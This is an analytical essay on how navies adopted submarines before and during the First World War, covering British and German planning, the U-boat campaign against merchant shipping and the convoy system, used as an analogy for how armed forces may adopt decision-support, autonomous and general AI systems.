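# What navies' adoption of submarines and aircraft carriers suggests about military adoption of AI

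## What does it mean for a military to adopt a new capability?

Military adoption is the process by which an armed force acquires a new weapon or system and changes itself to use it. These two steps often don't happen together. A force can buy a capability years before it works out what to do with it, and some forces never work it out. Navies' adoption of submarines and aircraft carriers in the first half of the twentieth century is well documented, and it bears on what armed forces will do with the artificial intelligence that many of them are now buying.

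When the First World War broke out in August 1914, France had 75 submarines, Britain 73 and Germany 31, according to *Naval Warfare* (Osborne 2014). Yet the German submarines mattered most. They sank 6,394 ships, totaling nearly 12 million tons, according to *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* (1914-1918-Online), and their attacks on neutral shipping brought the United States into the war, which sealed Germany's defeat. *The Submarine in Naval Warfare, 1901-2001* (Lautenschlager 1986) shows that before the war the German admiralty had no intention of using submarines against merchant shipping. It meant them to guard ports, scout for the fleet and pick off British warships. An observer in 1914 would have learned almost nothing from counting submarines about whose would change the war at sea, and reading the German war plans would not have helped.

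### The stages of adoption

The word "adopt" can refer to invention, purchase, combat demonstration or reorganization, which can happen decades apart. It helps to separate these events and ask what evidence would show that each had happened.

A capability has been invented once somebody has built something that works, if only in the sense that it does in trials roughly what its maker promised. David Bushnell's *Turtle* of 1776 was probably the first working submarine. Between 1860 and 1900, builders in various countries produced about fifty experimental submarines. Most of them dived and resurfaced with men inside, but none was a practical weapon.

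Purchase means acquiring the new system, without necessarily changing how the force fights. Contracts and budget lines are evidence of purchase, but a handful of trial units should not count. Lautenschlager's treatment of the submarine offers a reasonable test. He excludes the boats that navies paid for before 1901, because those were one-off projects for experiment and limited training, and counts from the end of that year, when France put submarines into regular service. He also sets a rough threshold of sixteen boats, one large flotilla, for a navy that could make some use of its submarines in a war, though he concedes that there is nothing special about sixteen. France reached that threshold in 1905.

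Even sixteen boats in regular service may not be much use. The first service submarines could operate only a few hundred miles from port and could not navigate under water, and Lautenschlager dates the first effective submarine to 1910. Navies had therefore assigned submarines to coast defence before the boats were capable of it. German boats had the range for commerce warfare, which means attacking merchant ships to cut off an enemy's trade and supplies, from 1913, but the admiralty did not want to use them for it. Purchase records alone would not reveal either problem.

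A combat demonstration is use in war that shows observers what a new capability can do. The evidence for one therefore has to include some sign that people noticed, such as reports from officers on the scene, staff studies, or orders that changed afterwards. It also matters exactly what the fighting demonstrated. On 22 September 1914, a single German submarine ambushed and sank three obsolete British cruisers. The sinkings showed that a submarine could destroy old, poorly protected ships that strayed into its path, but they showed very little about modern battleships. No submarine on either side sank a modern battleship with torpedoes during the war. A navy that concluded in October 1914 that the battleship was finished, or that submarines did not matter, would have been wrong about that war.

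Reorganization means changing missions, doctrine (the official teaching on how to fight), commands, careers and budgets to build the force around the new capability. Most scholars of "military innovation" mean something close to this. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, quoted in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022), define innovation as changes to the conduct of warfare that aim to increase military power, not as the hardware. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a study for the research organization RAND, explains that many states can now afford advanced equipment, but that it does little for them until they solve problems with command structures, tactics, training and support.

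Evidence of reorganization includes war plans that give the capability its own job, exercises that test whether it can do that job, and a promotion path that lets officers who specialize in it reach senior rank. The best single sign is probably a budget that grows at the expense of an older branch, because it means that someone senior has been overruled. By these standards, submarines fared badly for a long time. Holger Herwig's chapter *Innovation ignored* (1996) observes that in most cases navies found it hard even to define a specific mission for them.

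Adoption is the whole process from first purchase to completed reorganization. The stages need not happen in the order listed above, and a combat demonstration can come early, late or not at all. For example, the military historian Williamson Murray (2002) recounts in *Two Lectures* that the US Navy used war games at its Naval War College to work out a doctrine for aircraft carriers before it had an operational carrier. Reorganizing without evidence from combat is risky, though. In the same years the US Army Air Corps developed theories of air war that nobody could test in peacetime, and by the time the fighting started those theories had become dogma. Murray writes that American airmen had to learn the same lessons several times, and that many lives were lost as a result.

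### How navies expected to fight in 1914

Understanding either naval case requires knowing what admirals believed before the First World War. Most expected the battle fleet, a navy's concentrated force of battleships, to decide any war at sea. The strongest battleships were dreadnoughts, named after HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906, the first with an all-big-gun armament. The main influence on the admirals' thinking was Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval writer who held that a navy should keep its battleships together, seek out the enemy's main fleet and destroy it in one or a few decisive battles. The winner would then have command of the sea, meaning it could move its own trade and troops freely and stop the enemy from doing the same.

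This belief was reasonable. Lautenschlager argues that for three centuries, battles between fleets had been the only way to win control of the sea. Weaker navies could keep a fleet safely in port as a standing threat, wear the enemy down by attacking isolated ships, or attack its merchant shipping. Strategists regarded commerce warfare as a way to harass a stronger opponent, and few thought it could win a war on its own.

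British and German planners both worked within this picture. Britain's 1908 plan called for a close blockade, with warships stationed just off German ports, partly in the hope of provoking the German fleet into a battle it would lose. Germany, with fewer ships, hoped to use submarines and torpedo boats to reduce the blockading force until the two sides could fight on even terms. But torpedoes and mines had made the waters off an enemy port too dangerous, and by 1914 Britain planned a distant blockade instead, with cruisers patrolling between Orkney and Norway. This left Germany's submarines without the targets they were meant to attack.

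The Naval Submarine League's *The Submarine in World War I* describes the typical submarine of the period as a torpedo boat that could dive. It travelled mostly on the surface and submerged for the final approach, to within about 1,000 yards of the target, and to escape afterwards. A typical seagoing boat could cover 3,200 miles on the surface at 8 knots, but only 65 miles under water at 5 knots before its batteries ran down. The newest German boats had a surface range of 9,700 nautical miles, enough to spend four weeks on patrol 2,500 miles from base.

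The submarine could do little against a battle fleet. Even at a modest cruising speed, a fleet moved two or three times as fast as a submerged submarine, so the submarine could seldom get into position to fire. If it surfaced to catch up, it was still slower than the fleet and had to face the destroyers screening the battleships. Modern battleships were also hard to sink. Submarines from both sides torpedoed six dreadnoughts during the war, each moving slowly and alone, and all six returned to service after repairs.

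Merchant ships were slower, weaker and far more numerous than warships, but international law protected them. The prize rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and to get the crew to safety before sinking it. A cruiser could do this fairly easily. A submarine had a crew of about thirty, no room for prisoners and no men to spare to sail a captured ship to port, so the best it could do was put the merchant crew into lifeboats.

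At first, submarines could sink merchant ships while following the prize rules. In the first six months of the war, German submarine commanders, acting on their own initiative, sank ten merchant ships. They sank most of them by surfacing, ordering the ship to stop, letting the crew row clear and placing explosive charges in the hold. This also saved torpedoes, of which each boat carried only six. But submarines were fragile and lightly armed on the surface, and Britain began to mount guns on merchant ships and to send out Q-ships, decoys that looked like merchant ships but carried concealed guns. Germany responded with unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning in disregard of the prize rules. British deception and German ruthlessness each made the other easier to justify, and neutral ships and passengers suffered as a result.

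A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together under armed escort, which is an old practice. Escorts sink some submarines, but most of the benefit comes from preventing attacks. Ships that sail together give a submarine far fewer chances to sight anything than the same ships scattered across the ocean, and when it does sight a convoy, the escorts can force it to stay deep until the merchant ships have passed. Lautenschlager points out that the number of submarines sunk was therefore the wrong measure of success in this kind of war. The right measure was the number of merchant ships that arrived, which did not come naturally to officers who had trained to destroy the enemy's fleet.

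### Three kinds of military AI

"Military AI" needs some sorting of its own, because armed forces buy at least three different things under that name.

Decision-support systems are software that sorts information and recommends targets or actions to human commanders. One might search satellite images for vehicles, match them against intercepted radio signals and produce a ranked list of targets. A person still approves the strike, but how much that approval means depends on how long they have to look and what other information they can see.

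Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Human pilots steer many drones remotely, by radio or fibre-optic cable. In others, software takes over only for navigation or for the last stretch of the flight, after a person has picked the target, so a force can own many drones but very few autonomous weapons.

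General models are large language models and related models, which armed forces use mainly for staff work, meaning the planning, reporting and paperwork of a headquarters. They summarize intelligence, translate, draft orders, write software and compare possible courses of action. The boundary between general models and decision support is already blurred, because a developer can put a general model inside a targeting system and let officers question it in plain English.

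The evidence for each stage of adoption differs among autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, and general models. Observers can count autonomous weapons and see the wreckage from successful attacks. Decision-support systems are harder to observe. Outsiders can learn that a strike hit its target, but not whether the software found the target or whether an analyst would have found it anyway, so the system's combat demonstration may be visible only to the side that used it. A general model may never have an ordinary combat demonstration, because outsiders can't tell whether a headquarters plans twice as fast because of the model or because it has good officers. Purchase figures are most misleading for general models, since one contract can cover thousands of people who seldom log in. Smaller staffs, shorter planning cycles, or a change in who has authority to approve a strike would be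 better evidence.

### What moves a force, and what its rivals do

Scholars disagree about what leads a military to reorganize after it buys a new technology. Some argue that militaries change when combat shows them they must. Others argue that they change when their organization allows it, because armed forces "fiercely protect their institutional structures" and screen out technologies that threaten them, as Luttwak writes in *Reinventing Military Innovation*. Murray's lectures offer some support for both views. He finds that nearly all the major military changes of the Second World War had begun to appear by November 1918, so combat had already shown what to change. He also finds that armed forces rarely study their last war, and that when they do, they tend to pick out whatever confirms their existing beliefs.

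What counts as adoption also matters to a force's rivals, who have to decide how to react to what it buys. In an arms race, two or more rivals enlarge or improve their armed forces faster than they otherwise would, each largely in response to what the others are doing or what it expects them to do. Two states that both spend more on AI are not in an arms race if each would have spent the same without a rival.

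The competition in battleships between Britain and Germany fits the definition well. It began in 1898, when Germany set out to build an ocean-going navy that Britain saw as a threat. By 1914 Britain had 22 dreadnoughts and 13 more under construction, while Germany had 15 and 5 more on the way. Scientific American calls this an arms race, but adds that sea power mattered in the war because of the merchant fleets that carried weapons, raw materials and eventually American troops to the Allies, not because of these battleships. This somewhat understates the battleships' role, since the British fleet kept command of the North Sea and supported the blockade of Germany. Still, the two governments had raced in a class of ship whose numbers were easy to compare, and Germany's submarines, though fewer than half as many as Britain's, threatened those merchant fleets far more than its battleships did.

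## How did navies take up the submarine before 1914?

Britain went to war in 1914 with one of the two largest submarine forces in the world, after discouraging the invention for most of the previous century. In 1804 the American inventor Robert Fulton offered to build a submarine for Britain to use against Napoleon, and the prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, wanted to support him. Lord St Vincent, the admiral then serving as navy minister, thought Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which those who commanded the sea did not want" and which would end their command if it worked. St Vincent's view prevailed, and Britain did nothing to encourage submarines for the next ninety-six years, apart from some wavering in the 1880s (Uhlig 2004, *The Submarine, 1776–1918*).

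Uhlig thinks this was sound policy. Britain had the strongest surface fleet, so it had the most to lose from a weapon that let a small vessel sink a large one. The same reasoning made the submarine attractive to France. Admiral Aube, the minister who ordered the French navy's first submarines in 1886, expected France to be on the defensive in any future naval war, according to Harrison's *BR 3043* (1979), the Ministry of Defence's technical history of British submarines. Later French enthusiasts were more ambitious. They accepted that British industry would always produce more surface ships, but hoped submarines would make up the difference.

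### What the early boats lacked

The navies that wanted a submarine did not get one much sooner, which suggests that resistance like St Vincent's was not what held it back.

The *Gymnote*, the first real submarine built for the French navy, began trials in 1888. It was small, electric and unarmed, and it could not stay level under water. The *Gustave-Zédé* of 1893 was about nine times as heavy and, in Harrison's words, a failure "in almost every respect" until the navy had spent several years altering it. The *Narval*, launched in 1899, had more promise as a weapon, but it took at least fifteen minutes to dive and left its crew exhausted and sick. The US Navy did little better. It invited designs in 1888, obtained funding in 1893 and signed a contract in 1895 with the inventor John Holland's company. That boat was out of date before the company finished it, so the company agreed to refund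 the money in return for a new contract. In April 1900 the navy bought Holland's ninth design, the *Holland*, for $150,000.

Early submarines were commonly unstable under water. The boats that the Swedish engineer Torsten Nordenfelt sold to Greece and Turkey in the 1880s were fast and manageable near the surface but failed completely once fully submerged. Holland solved this by flooding the ballast tanks only until the boat was barely afloat. The motor then drove it forward while horizontal rudders angled it down, so the crew could steer it up and down much as they steered it left and right. Uhlig regards this as Holland's biggest advance over other designers.

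Britain changed its policy in 1900, the year the first workable submarines appeared. In April the navy minister, Viscount Goschen, was still telling Parliament that the submarine was a weapon for powers on the defensive, and that building submarines was no answer to it because one submarine could not fight another. In December the Admiralty ordered five boats of Holland's type from the shipbuilder Vickers. Uhlig attributes the change to France. The two countries had nearly gone to war in 1898, and French exercises that year had suggested that submarines might deprive Britain of its command of the sea, at least near the French coast. The Admiralty then moved quickly. Harrison understands that it placed the order before any of its officials had inspected a boat of this type. The first British boat began sea trials in April 1902, some months ahead of its American equivalent.

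Harrison concludes that waiting did Britain little harm. This is a convenient finding for an official history, and nobody can know what the world's richest navy would have achieved if it had paid for experiments from the 1860s. But France paid for them from 1886 and had only the troubled *Narval* to show for it by 1900, so technical difficulty seems to explain most of the delay until then.

Navies of the time could also buy new technology quickly. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated radio to the British and American navies in 1899, and by the end of 1904 the US Navy had 59 sets on ships and ashore. The comparison with submarines is imperfect, because radio worked when Marconi offered it and made the existing fleet more useful. But its quick adoption counts against the idea that admirals of this generation disliked novelty as such.

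Lautenschlager dates regular submarine service to December 1901 in France, August 1902 in Britain, January 1903 in the United States and June 1904 in Russia. By the end of 1909 each of the four navies had between one and four flotillas of sixteen boats, though the boats were still poor.

The worst problem was the engine. Batteries ran down quickly, so a submarine needed another source of power on the surface. Steam required a boiler and a funnel, which made diving slow. Gasoline allowed a quick dive, and the British, American and Russian navies chose it, but its vapour was poisonous and liable to explode. The French were the first to try diesel engines, which were much safer, but had so much trouble with the early ones that they went back to steam and all-electric boats and lost much of their lead.

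The boats could not navigate under water because a magnetic compass is unreliable inside a steel hull full of electrical equipment. The gyrocompass solved this with a spinning wheel that lines up with the Earth's axis and so points to true north whatever surrounds it. Submarines also needed accurate and reliable torpedoes, because a submarine gives itself away when it fires, carries only enough torpedoes for one or two attempts, and has little to defend itself with if the first ones miss or fail to explode.

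The German submarine U-9, which entered service in 1910, was the first to combine tolerable range, navigation, torpedoes and engines. It could reach a patrol area 1,000 miles from base and stay there for five days. It had fairly reliable torpedoes and the first gyrocompass in any submarine. Its kerosene engines were relatively safe but gave off clouds of white exhaust, so the navy stockpiled a more expensive fuel for wartime. German submarines began using diesel engines in 1913.

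Lautenschlager sets a demanding standard by choosing U-9 as the first effective submarine. Sixteen British D- and E-class boats joined the fleet between 1911 and 1914 with the range to operate off the German coast, but they had no gyrocompass until 1914, so by his test they were hardly effective before then. Submarines probably became effective more gradually than a single date implies.

After 1900, more of the delay came from navies' own choices, such as fitting a gyrocompass four years after the Germans did, or the French staying loyal to steam. The British also had trouble with a contract. Vickers held a near monopoly on building submarines in Britain, which had suited the Admiralty when orders were few and secrecy was important. By 1911 the firm was falling behind. The Admiralty had to give two years' notice to end the contract, and in the meantime it could bring in other shipyards only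 by using designs that Vickers had not worked on. It turned to Italian and French designs, and by August 1916 it had sold all seven of the resulting boats to Italy. The Admiralty wanted more submarines, and its trouble came from having tied itself to one supplier, not from hostility to the boats.

### How many boats, and for what?

On 1 January 1901, France, the United States, Britain and Italy had about 30 submarines between them, built or under construction. By 1 January 1914 the world total was about 400, according to *The Submarine*, a 1916 newspaper article. Growth looks less even when only completed boats in the main navies are counted.

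| Navy | December 1908 | March 1911 | August 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 45 | 62 | 73 |
| France | 49 | 58 | 55 |
| United States | – | – | 30 |
| Germany | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Russia | – | – | 22 |

The earlier figures are ministers' answers to Parliament, in Hansard (1908) and Hansard (1911). Those for 1914 are Uhlig's, from Paul Halpern's naval history of the war. Other counts differ, and whether Britain or France had the largest force depends on the source. Osborne counts twenty more French boats and three more German ones than Uhlig, while *The Submarine Torpedo Boat*, a book of the period, lists 41 for France, 79 for Britain and 30 for Russia. The counts probably differ because they include different old, experimental or unfinished boats. The German figure is fairly secure, since Winston Churchill, who became navy minister in 1911, gave Parliament the same number, with another 16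 under construction or authorised (Hansard, *German Submarines*).

After forty years of prototypes, four navies put submarines into service within thirty months, and the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe treat the submarine as a technology that took effect quickly. There was little sudden growth in the next ten years. Britain's total grew by 17 between the end of 1908 and March 1911, but by only 11 in the more than three years after that. The French total hardly changed. Only Germany's rose sharply, from a very low base.

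Spending on submarines was rising faster than the number of boats. Hansard (1914) shows British votes for submarine construction more than doubling, from about £510,000 in 1910–11 to £1.1 million in 1914–15. Germany had far fewer submarines but voted more than Britain in each of the first three of those years and slightly more over all five, about £4.4 million against £4.2 million.

Britain's A, B and C classes were small boats for coastal defence, with limited range. Germany started late and had few boats of this kind. When an MP asked about the German lead in spending, Churchill replied that the British lead in submarines was very large and that no part of the naval programme was in a more satisfactory state, according to Hansard (1912). The Admiralty became less confident at the end of 1913, when it discovered that Germany was spending nearly all of this money on long-range boats. It drew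 up a comparable design, the G class, and ordered the first of fourteen in July 1914.

Navies bought submarines to defend coasts and sink warships. The British meant their first ones to replace the mines that guarded harbours, and to keep raiders and invaders away from the coast. From 1904, Sweden and other countries with small navies bought a few for the same purpose. Once submarines could go further, the British planned to send these longer-range boats, which they called "overseas boats", to wait outside German naval bases. The French and Americans meant to station theirs up to a thousand miles from home, to sink as much of an approaching fleet as they could.

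Hardly any navy bought submarines to attack merchant shipping. Since the late nineteenth century, a group of French naval thinkers called the *Jeune École* ("young school") had proposed beating Britain by destroying its trade, but with surface ships. The Naval Submarine League quotes Churchill saying in 1913 that he did not believe sinking merchant ships with submarines "would ever be done by a civilized power".

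### Was Britain about to replace its battleships?

Some historians believe that the Royal Navy was preparing to reorganize around the submarine before submarines had been proven in war. The leading advocate of this view is Nicholas Lambert, whose *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* first appeared in 1999. Lambert argues that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head as First Sea Lord from 1904 to 1910, had a radically new approach to naval defence, which he concealed mainly for political reasons. Under what Lambert calls "flotilla defence", destroyers and submarines would make the narrow waters around Britain impassable to large warships. Britain's own big ships could then protect the rest of the empire.

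In January 1904 Fisher wrote to the director of naval intelligence that the submarine would displace the gun and transform naval tactics, and that the navy should double its output of submarines at any cost. But his actions in office are harder for Lambert to explain. Fisher created a new Home Fleet of the latest battleships and stationed it facing the North Sea, and the war plans of 1907 and 1908 relied on battleships to defeat the Germans. Lambert argues that these plans were a smokescreen, written to rebut a rival admiral who had accused the Admiralty of having no plan, and that the Admiralty did not write down its real intentions until 1912.

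*Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (Seligmann, 2015) reviews the documents that conflict with this argument. George Ballard, the officer who oversaw the 1907 plans, wrote in 1909 that they drew on the views of senior officers and that the navy had officially accepted them. The war plans of March 1909 are even stronger evidence against the argument. They existed only in typescript, and the Admiralty sent them only to the commanders who would have to carry them out. The Admiralty pulped its own master copy in 1959, but Fisher's assistant had kept a copy. Under these plans, destroyers would watch the German coast and give warning when the enemy fleet left port. The 22 best battleships would then come south from Scotland to meet it, while the 25 next best covered the southern North Sea.

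Lambert could reply that Fisher was hiding his intentions from his own admirals too, but if the admirals in command had orders to fight with battleships, the navy would have done so. Seligmann also makes a strong objection to the revisionists' method. He says they tend to accept documents that fit their theory and dismiss the others as propaganda, or suggest that somebody destroyed the papers that would have proved their point. Only about two per cent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, but its indexes still list the files it once held, so anyone can check a claim that a particular file existed.

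The position in July 1914 is harder to settle because the two sides agree on much of it. The Admiralty planned to replace some of the battleships in its 1914 programme with torpedo craft, a category that includes submarines. The archives show that the navy's leaders were discussing the subject. On Christmas Day, Churchill (1913) sent the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, a minute about a paper by Fisher on submarines, and within three weeks they had written him a memorandum on the battleship programme. Historians disagree about the purpose of the substitution. Christopher Bell, in a reply to Lambert summarized by Capet (2013), considers the change evolutionary and thinks it served a conservative strategy.

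A July 1913 paper by the Admiralty's war staff supports Bell. It suggested that better submarines might "enable us to revive the strategy of close blockade" (quoted in David Morgan-Owen, Defence in Depth, 2015). The Admiralty soon adopted this as policy, planning for submarines to take over the watch off German ports that surface ships had had to give up. Churchill also wanted submarines to protect British interests in the Mediterranean, but he still insisted on many more large warships than Germany had.

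Seligmann points out that the Royal Navy did not drop a battleship in favour of submarines in 1914. This proves less than he suggests, because war broke out while the change was still under consideration. The orders already placed are better evidence. In Morgan-Owen's collection *Jutland, History, and the First World War* (2017), Seligmann counts 32 dreadnought battleships ordered for the navy by August 1914.

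Historians still disagree about the revisionist case. In the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the entry on Fisher treats it as highly contentious because the case gives more weight to a few remarks by a man prone to exaggeration than to what he did, while the entry on British war planning accepts much of it. The documents still favour the sceptics. Lambert's case is strongest on a narrower point, that in 1914 the Admiralty was willing to give up some battleships for smaller craft before a war had shown that it should. That would have moved a little money away from the battle fleet, for a plan that still depended on that fleet.

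Few people outside the Admiralty could have known this. In June 1914 Admiral Sir Percy Scott argued publicly for cutting battleship construction and relying on newer weapons. Admiral Sir Francis Bridgeman answered that the time for such radical changes had not arrived, though later developments might bring it, according to a press cable from London. On 13 July an MP asked Churchill whether the submarine and the aeroplane would allow the government to build fewer battleships. Churchill replied that he could not deal with so large an issue in answering a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1914).

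## What did combat change between 1914 and 1918?

Ten weeks after Churchill declined to tell Parliament whether submarines would let Britain build fewer battleships, the German submarine U-9 sank the British cruisers *Aboukir*, *Hogue* and *Cressy* in the southern North Sea. Spindler, a German rear admiral who worked on submarine construction during the war, wrote in 1926 that some experts took this to mean the battleship's supremacy was in question. He thought they had gone too far, since the British fleet kept command of the sea. Submarines threatened Britain far more when they attacked merchant ships, and the British had no ready defence against that.

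### The campaign against warships

For the first few months of the war, German submarines cruised alone in the North Sea to wear down the British fleet, searching for warships or waiting outside British harbours. Apart from U-9's three sinkings, they sank a handful of ships, including the old battleship *Formidable* in the English Channel. Most boats had no success. Some saw warships but could not get within torpedo range, and others fired but missed because the target's crew saw the torpedo's track and turned away. Spindler called the method very inefficient and concluded that it had not appreciably narrowed the gap between the two fleets.

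Submarines were also poor scouts. Uhlig explains that a submerged boat could neither send nor receive radio signals. To report a sighting, it had to surface and rig a cumbersome aerial, then take it down before diving. It also had to sail long before the faster surface ships, so it was out of touch with the fleet commander once it reached hostile waters. Spindler gives the boats more credit because their reports kept the German command informed about British patrols. Those reports helped with planning raids, but they were little use to an admiral at sea who needed to know the enemy fleet's current position.

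The Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, the largest clash between the two battle fleets, showed how hard it was to coordinate submarines with a fleet. The German navy stationed twelve submarines off British bases to catch the British fleet on its way out and back. The German fleet was due to sail on 23 May but was delayed until the end of the month. By then the submarines' crews had spent eight days close to enemy patrols, and most did not receive in time the radio order to stay one more day. The British fleet passed most of them in the dark. The day after the battle, submarines happened to meet two damaged British battleships going home without escorts, but their torpedoes missed both.

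A second attempt, on 19 August 1916, went better. The submarines lay further out, in lines that their commander could move by radio from a German battleship. Six of the ten boats sighted the British force, and five fired torpedoes, sinking the cruisers *Nottingham* and *Falmouth*. They sank no battleships, but Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, concluded that it was unwise to take the fleet far south without enough destroyers to screen every ship. Lautenschlager regards this kind of constraint on fleet movements as the submarine's greatest success against battle fleets in the war. Spindler thought the method could have gone further, but the German navy gave it up after two tries because, from early 1917, it wanted every available boat for attacks on trade.

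### Why Germany turned to merchant ships

The change of mission had more to do with Germany's wider situation than with the success of its U-boats, as the British called German submarines, which had sunk few merchant ships by early 1915. British cruisers had ended Germany's overseas trade and detained more than seven hundred neutral ships with cargoes bound for German ports. In the first year or so of the war, they captured more German merchant ships than Britain lost to U-boats, so Britain's merchant fleet grew. The German battle fleet could do nothing about this. Lautenschlager finds that the German naval staff began to think seriously about cutting Britain's supply lines only when the war on land had settled into stalemate.

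German naval officers promoted the idea of starving Britain with submarines before the navy had seriously calculated what it would take. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* reports that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the German battle fleet, told an American reporter in late 1914 that England wanted to starve Germany and that "we can play the same game". Another officer passed the fleet's leaders a story by Arthur Conan Doyle in which eight submarines starve Britain out in six weeks. The only prewar study of the question, by a lieutenant named Ulrich-Eberhard Blum, had estimated that at least 222 boats would be needed. Germany had about thirty when it declared a submarine blockade of the British Isles in February 1915.

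On 7 May 1915 a submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. American protests led the German admiralty to restrict its captains more and more tightly, and the blockade formally ended after six months. Germany sent most of its North Sea boats to the Mediterranean, away from the routes that mattered most to Britain. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a sinking caused a crisis with Washington, Germany gave assurances, and later it broke them.

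By late 1916 the pressure to try again was much stronger. Germany's enemies had more people and resources, its allies were weak, and in Gay's words the army "was running out of better ideas". Submarines had also improved. Newer boats carried eight to twelve torpedoes instead of six, and September 1916 was the first month in which submarines sank more than 200,000 tons of shipping.

On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the admiralty staff, presented a calculation that bankers, grain merchants and professors had helped him prepare. He estimated that Britain had about 10.75 million tons of merchant shipping available. He expected submarines attacking without warning to sink 600,000 tons a month for four months and 500,000 a month after that. Fear would keep another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping in port, and German crews would disable most of the 1.4 million tons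 of German ships interned abroad before anyone could use them. He concluded that Britain would lose 39 per cent of its available tonnage and sue for peace within five months. Holtzendorff accepted that the United States might join the war, because he thought American troops and money would arrive too late to matter.

Herwig points out that even the plan's opponents argued over Holtzendorff's statistics. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, reviewed and criticized them three times in 1916 but failed to move the debate to other grounds. On 9 January 1917 the emperor, the chancellor and the military leaders agreed to begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February.

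Admiral Reinhard Scheer, the fleet commander, wrote in his memoirs, which War Times Journal reproduces, that the Allies' refusal of a German peace offer in December led to this decision. That account suited Scheer, who had wanted the campaign, but the refusal probably did weaken its opponents. The navy also had its own interest in the campaign, since its battleships had been idle for most of the war and Holtzendorff argued that only submarines could save Germany as a sea power. The sinkings of 1916 made his numbers believable, but Germany would have had little reason to risk war with America without the blockade and the deadlock on land.

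### A new mission for an old organization

Germany changed what its submarines did much faster than it changed the navy itself. On 1 February 1917 it had 111 submarines. About a third were under repair at any time and another third were travelling to or from their patrol areas. Herwig therefore estimates that 32 were on patrol around Britain, with only 20 off the west coast, where most of the vital traffic passed.

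The navy could have had more submarines. It ordered none in the eight months from September 1915 to May 1916, and the shipyards delivered only 12 boats on schedule, while 114 came nine months late. The navy did not set up a central office for building submarines until December 1917. Before the war, Tirpitz had declined to spend more on them because he feared this would take money from battleships. In the spring of 1917, at the height of the campaign, his successor, Eduard von Capelle, was considering where to lay up the submarines after the war. That October he worried that unlimited submarine orders would disrupt officers' promotions and the balance of the battle fleet.

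Spindler calls the same effort extraordinary and says it put 343 new submarines into service by giving them priority over other defence needs. He had worked in the section responsible for building them, though, and Herwig's record of orders and late deliveries is hard to reconcile with Spindler's claim that submarines had priority. Combat had given the German navy a new mission, but its officers' careers and budgets still depended on battleships.

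### How Britain answered

Britain first tried to hunt the submarines. It built hundreds of minesweepers, sloops (small escort warships) and destroyers, and sent them to patrol the approaches to its ports, as far as five hundred miles out. The crews could search only by eye for small vessels that could dive as soon as they spotted a warship. Uhlig suspects that the Royal Navy preferred patrols because it saw hunting as offensive and escorting merchant ships as defensive, and believed that attack was the best defence.

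The patrols did not stop the losses. In the first six months of the unrestricted campaign, submarines sank an average of 614,000 tons a month, and by the spring of 1917 one in four ships that left a British port did not return. In April Jellicoe, by then First Sea Lord, told the American admiral William Sims that the Germans would win unless Britain stopped the losses soon, and that he could see no way to stop them.

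One obstacle to convoys was the Admiralty's belief that far too many ships came and went for the navy to escort them. Two of its officers, Reginald Henderson and Kenneth Dewar, found that the true number of ocean-going arrivals and departures was much smaller than the published one, according to Roads to the Great War (2022), a history blog. The lower figure made escorts look feasible, but it also made the losses look worse, since they were a larger share of the traffic.

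The navy was already running convoys. It had escorted troopships and its own supply vessels since the start of the war, and in February 1917, at the French navy's insistence, it began escorting coal ships across the Channel, with very few losses. It called these convoys "controlled sailings" to mislead the Germans, but the term also misled the Admiralty, according to Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*. Waters was an Admiralty historian who spent years after the Second World War analysing shipping losses.

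On 1 May the Admiralty telegraphed Washington that it had adopted a comprehensive convoy scheme in principle. In the telegram, which the Naval History and Heritage Command has published, the Admiralty proposed that ships gather at New York and at Hampton Roads in Virginia, with a convoy leaving each port every fourth day. It asked the Americans for about fourteen escorts for the New York route. Regular ocean convoys to Britain began in July and outward ones in August. By November 90 per cent of ocean-going ships sailed in convoy, though Britain did not complete its coastal system until October 1918.

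### The arithmetic of convoy

A rough calculation shows that ships are much harder for submarines to find when they sail together. People who doubted convoys, including Holtzendorff, often argued instead that a convoy would be a big, slow target that was easy for submarines to find.

Suppose a submarine can sight a ship from ten miles away. Any submarine in a strip of sea twenty miles wide along a lone ship's route could then sight it. A convoy of forty ships might be two miles across, which widens the strip to twenty-two miles. Forty ships sailing separately would have forty strips, each twenty miles wide. Sailing in convoy therefore cuts the expected number of sightings by a factor of about 36 (40 × 20 ÷ 22).

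To make up for this, a submarine would have had to sink about 36 times as many ships each time it met a convoy, and it did not carry enough torpedoes. Escorts also forced it to dive, and then it could seldom attack unless it was already ahead of the convoy. Karl Dönitz, who later commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War, lost his own submarine attacking a convoy in October 1918. He recalled that the oceans "at once became bare and empty". A lone submarine that met a convoy might sink one or two ships, or several, but the rest steamed on.

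U-boats sighted only 39 of the 219 Atlantic convoys that sailed between October and December 1917, according to Weapons and Warfare. In May 1918, eight U-boats spent about a fortnight in the south-western approaches to Britain to intercept convoys. Thirty-six convoys passed through. The U-boats found five, attacked all five and sank three ships. They also sank two ships that were sailing alone. Most of the convoys got through undetected, even though the escorts sank none of the submarines.

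Uhlig takes this case from Vice Admiral Sir Arthur Hezlet, a British submarine officer and historian, who thought eight boats would probably have sunk a hundred ships or more in a similar period a year earlier. That estimate looks high. Ships sunk by U-boats in the war averaged 2,400 tons, so 614,000 tons a month is roughly 250 ships for the whole force. Eight boats were about a quarter of those on patrol around Britain in early 1917, so their share for a fortnight would be about thirty ships. Even so, a fall from thirty to five is very large. Waters finds that the loss rate for ships sailing alone was rarely less than twice the rate for ships in convoy, and was often ten to twenty times as high.

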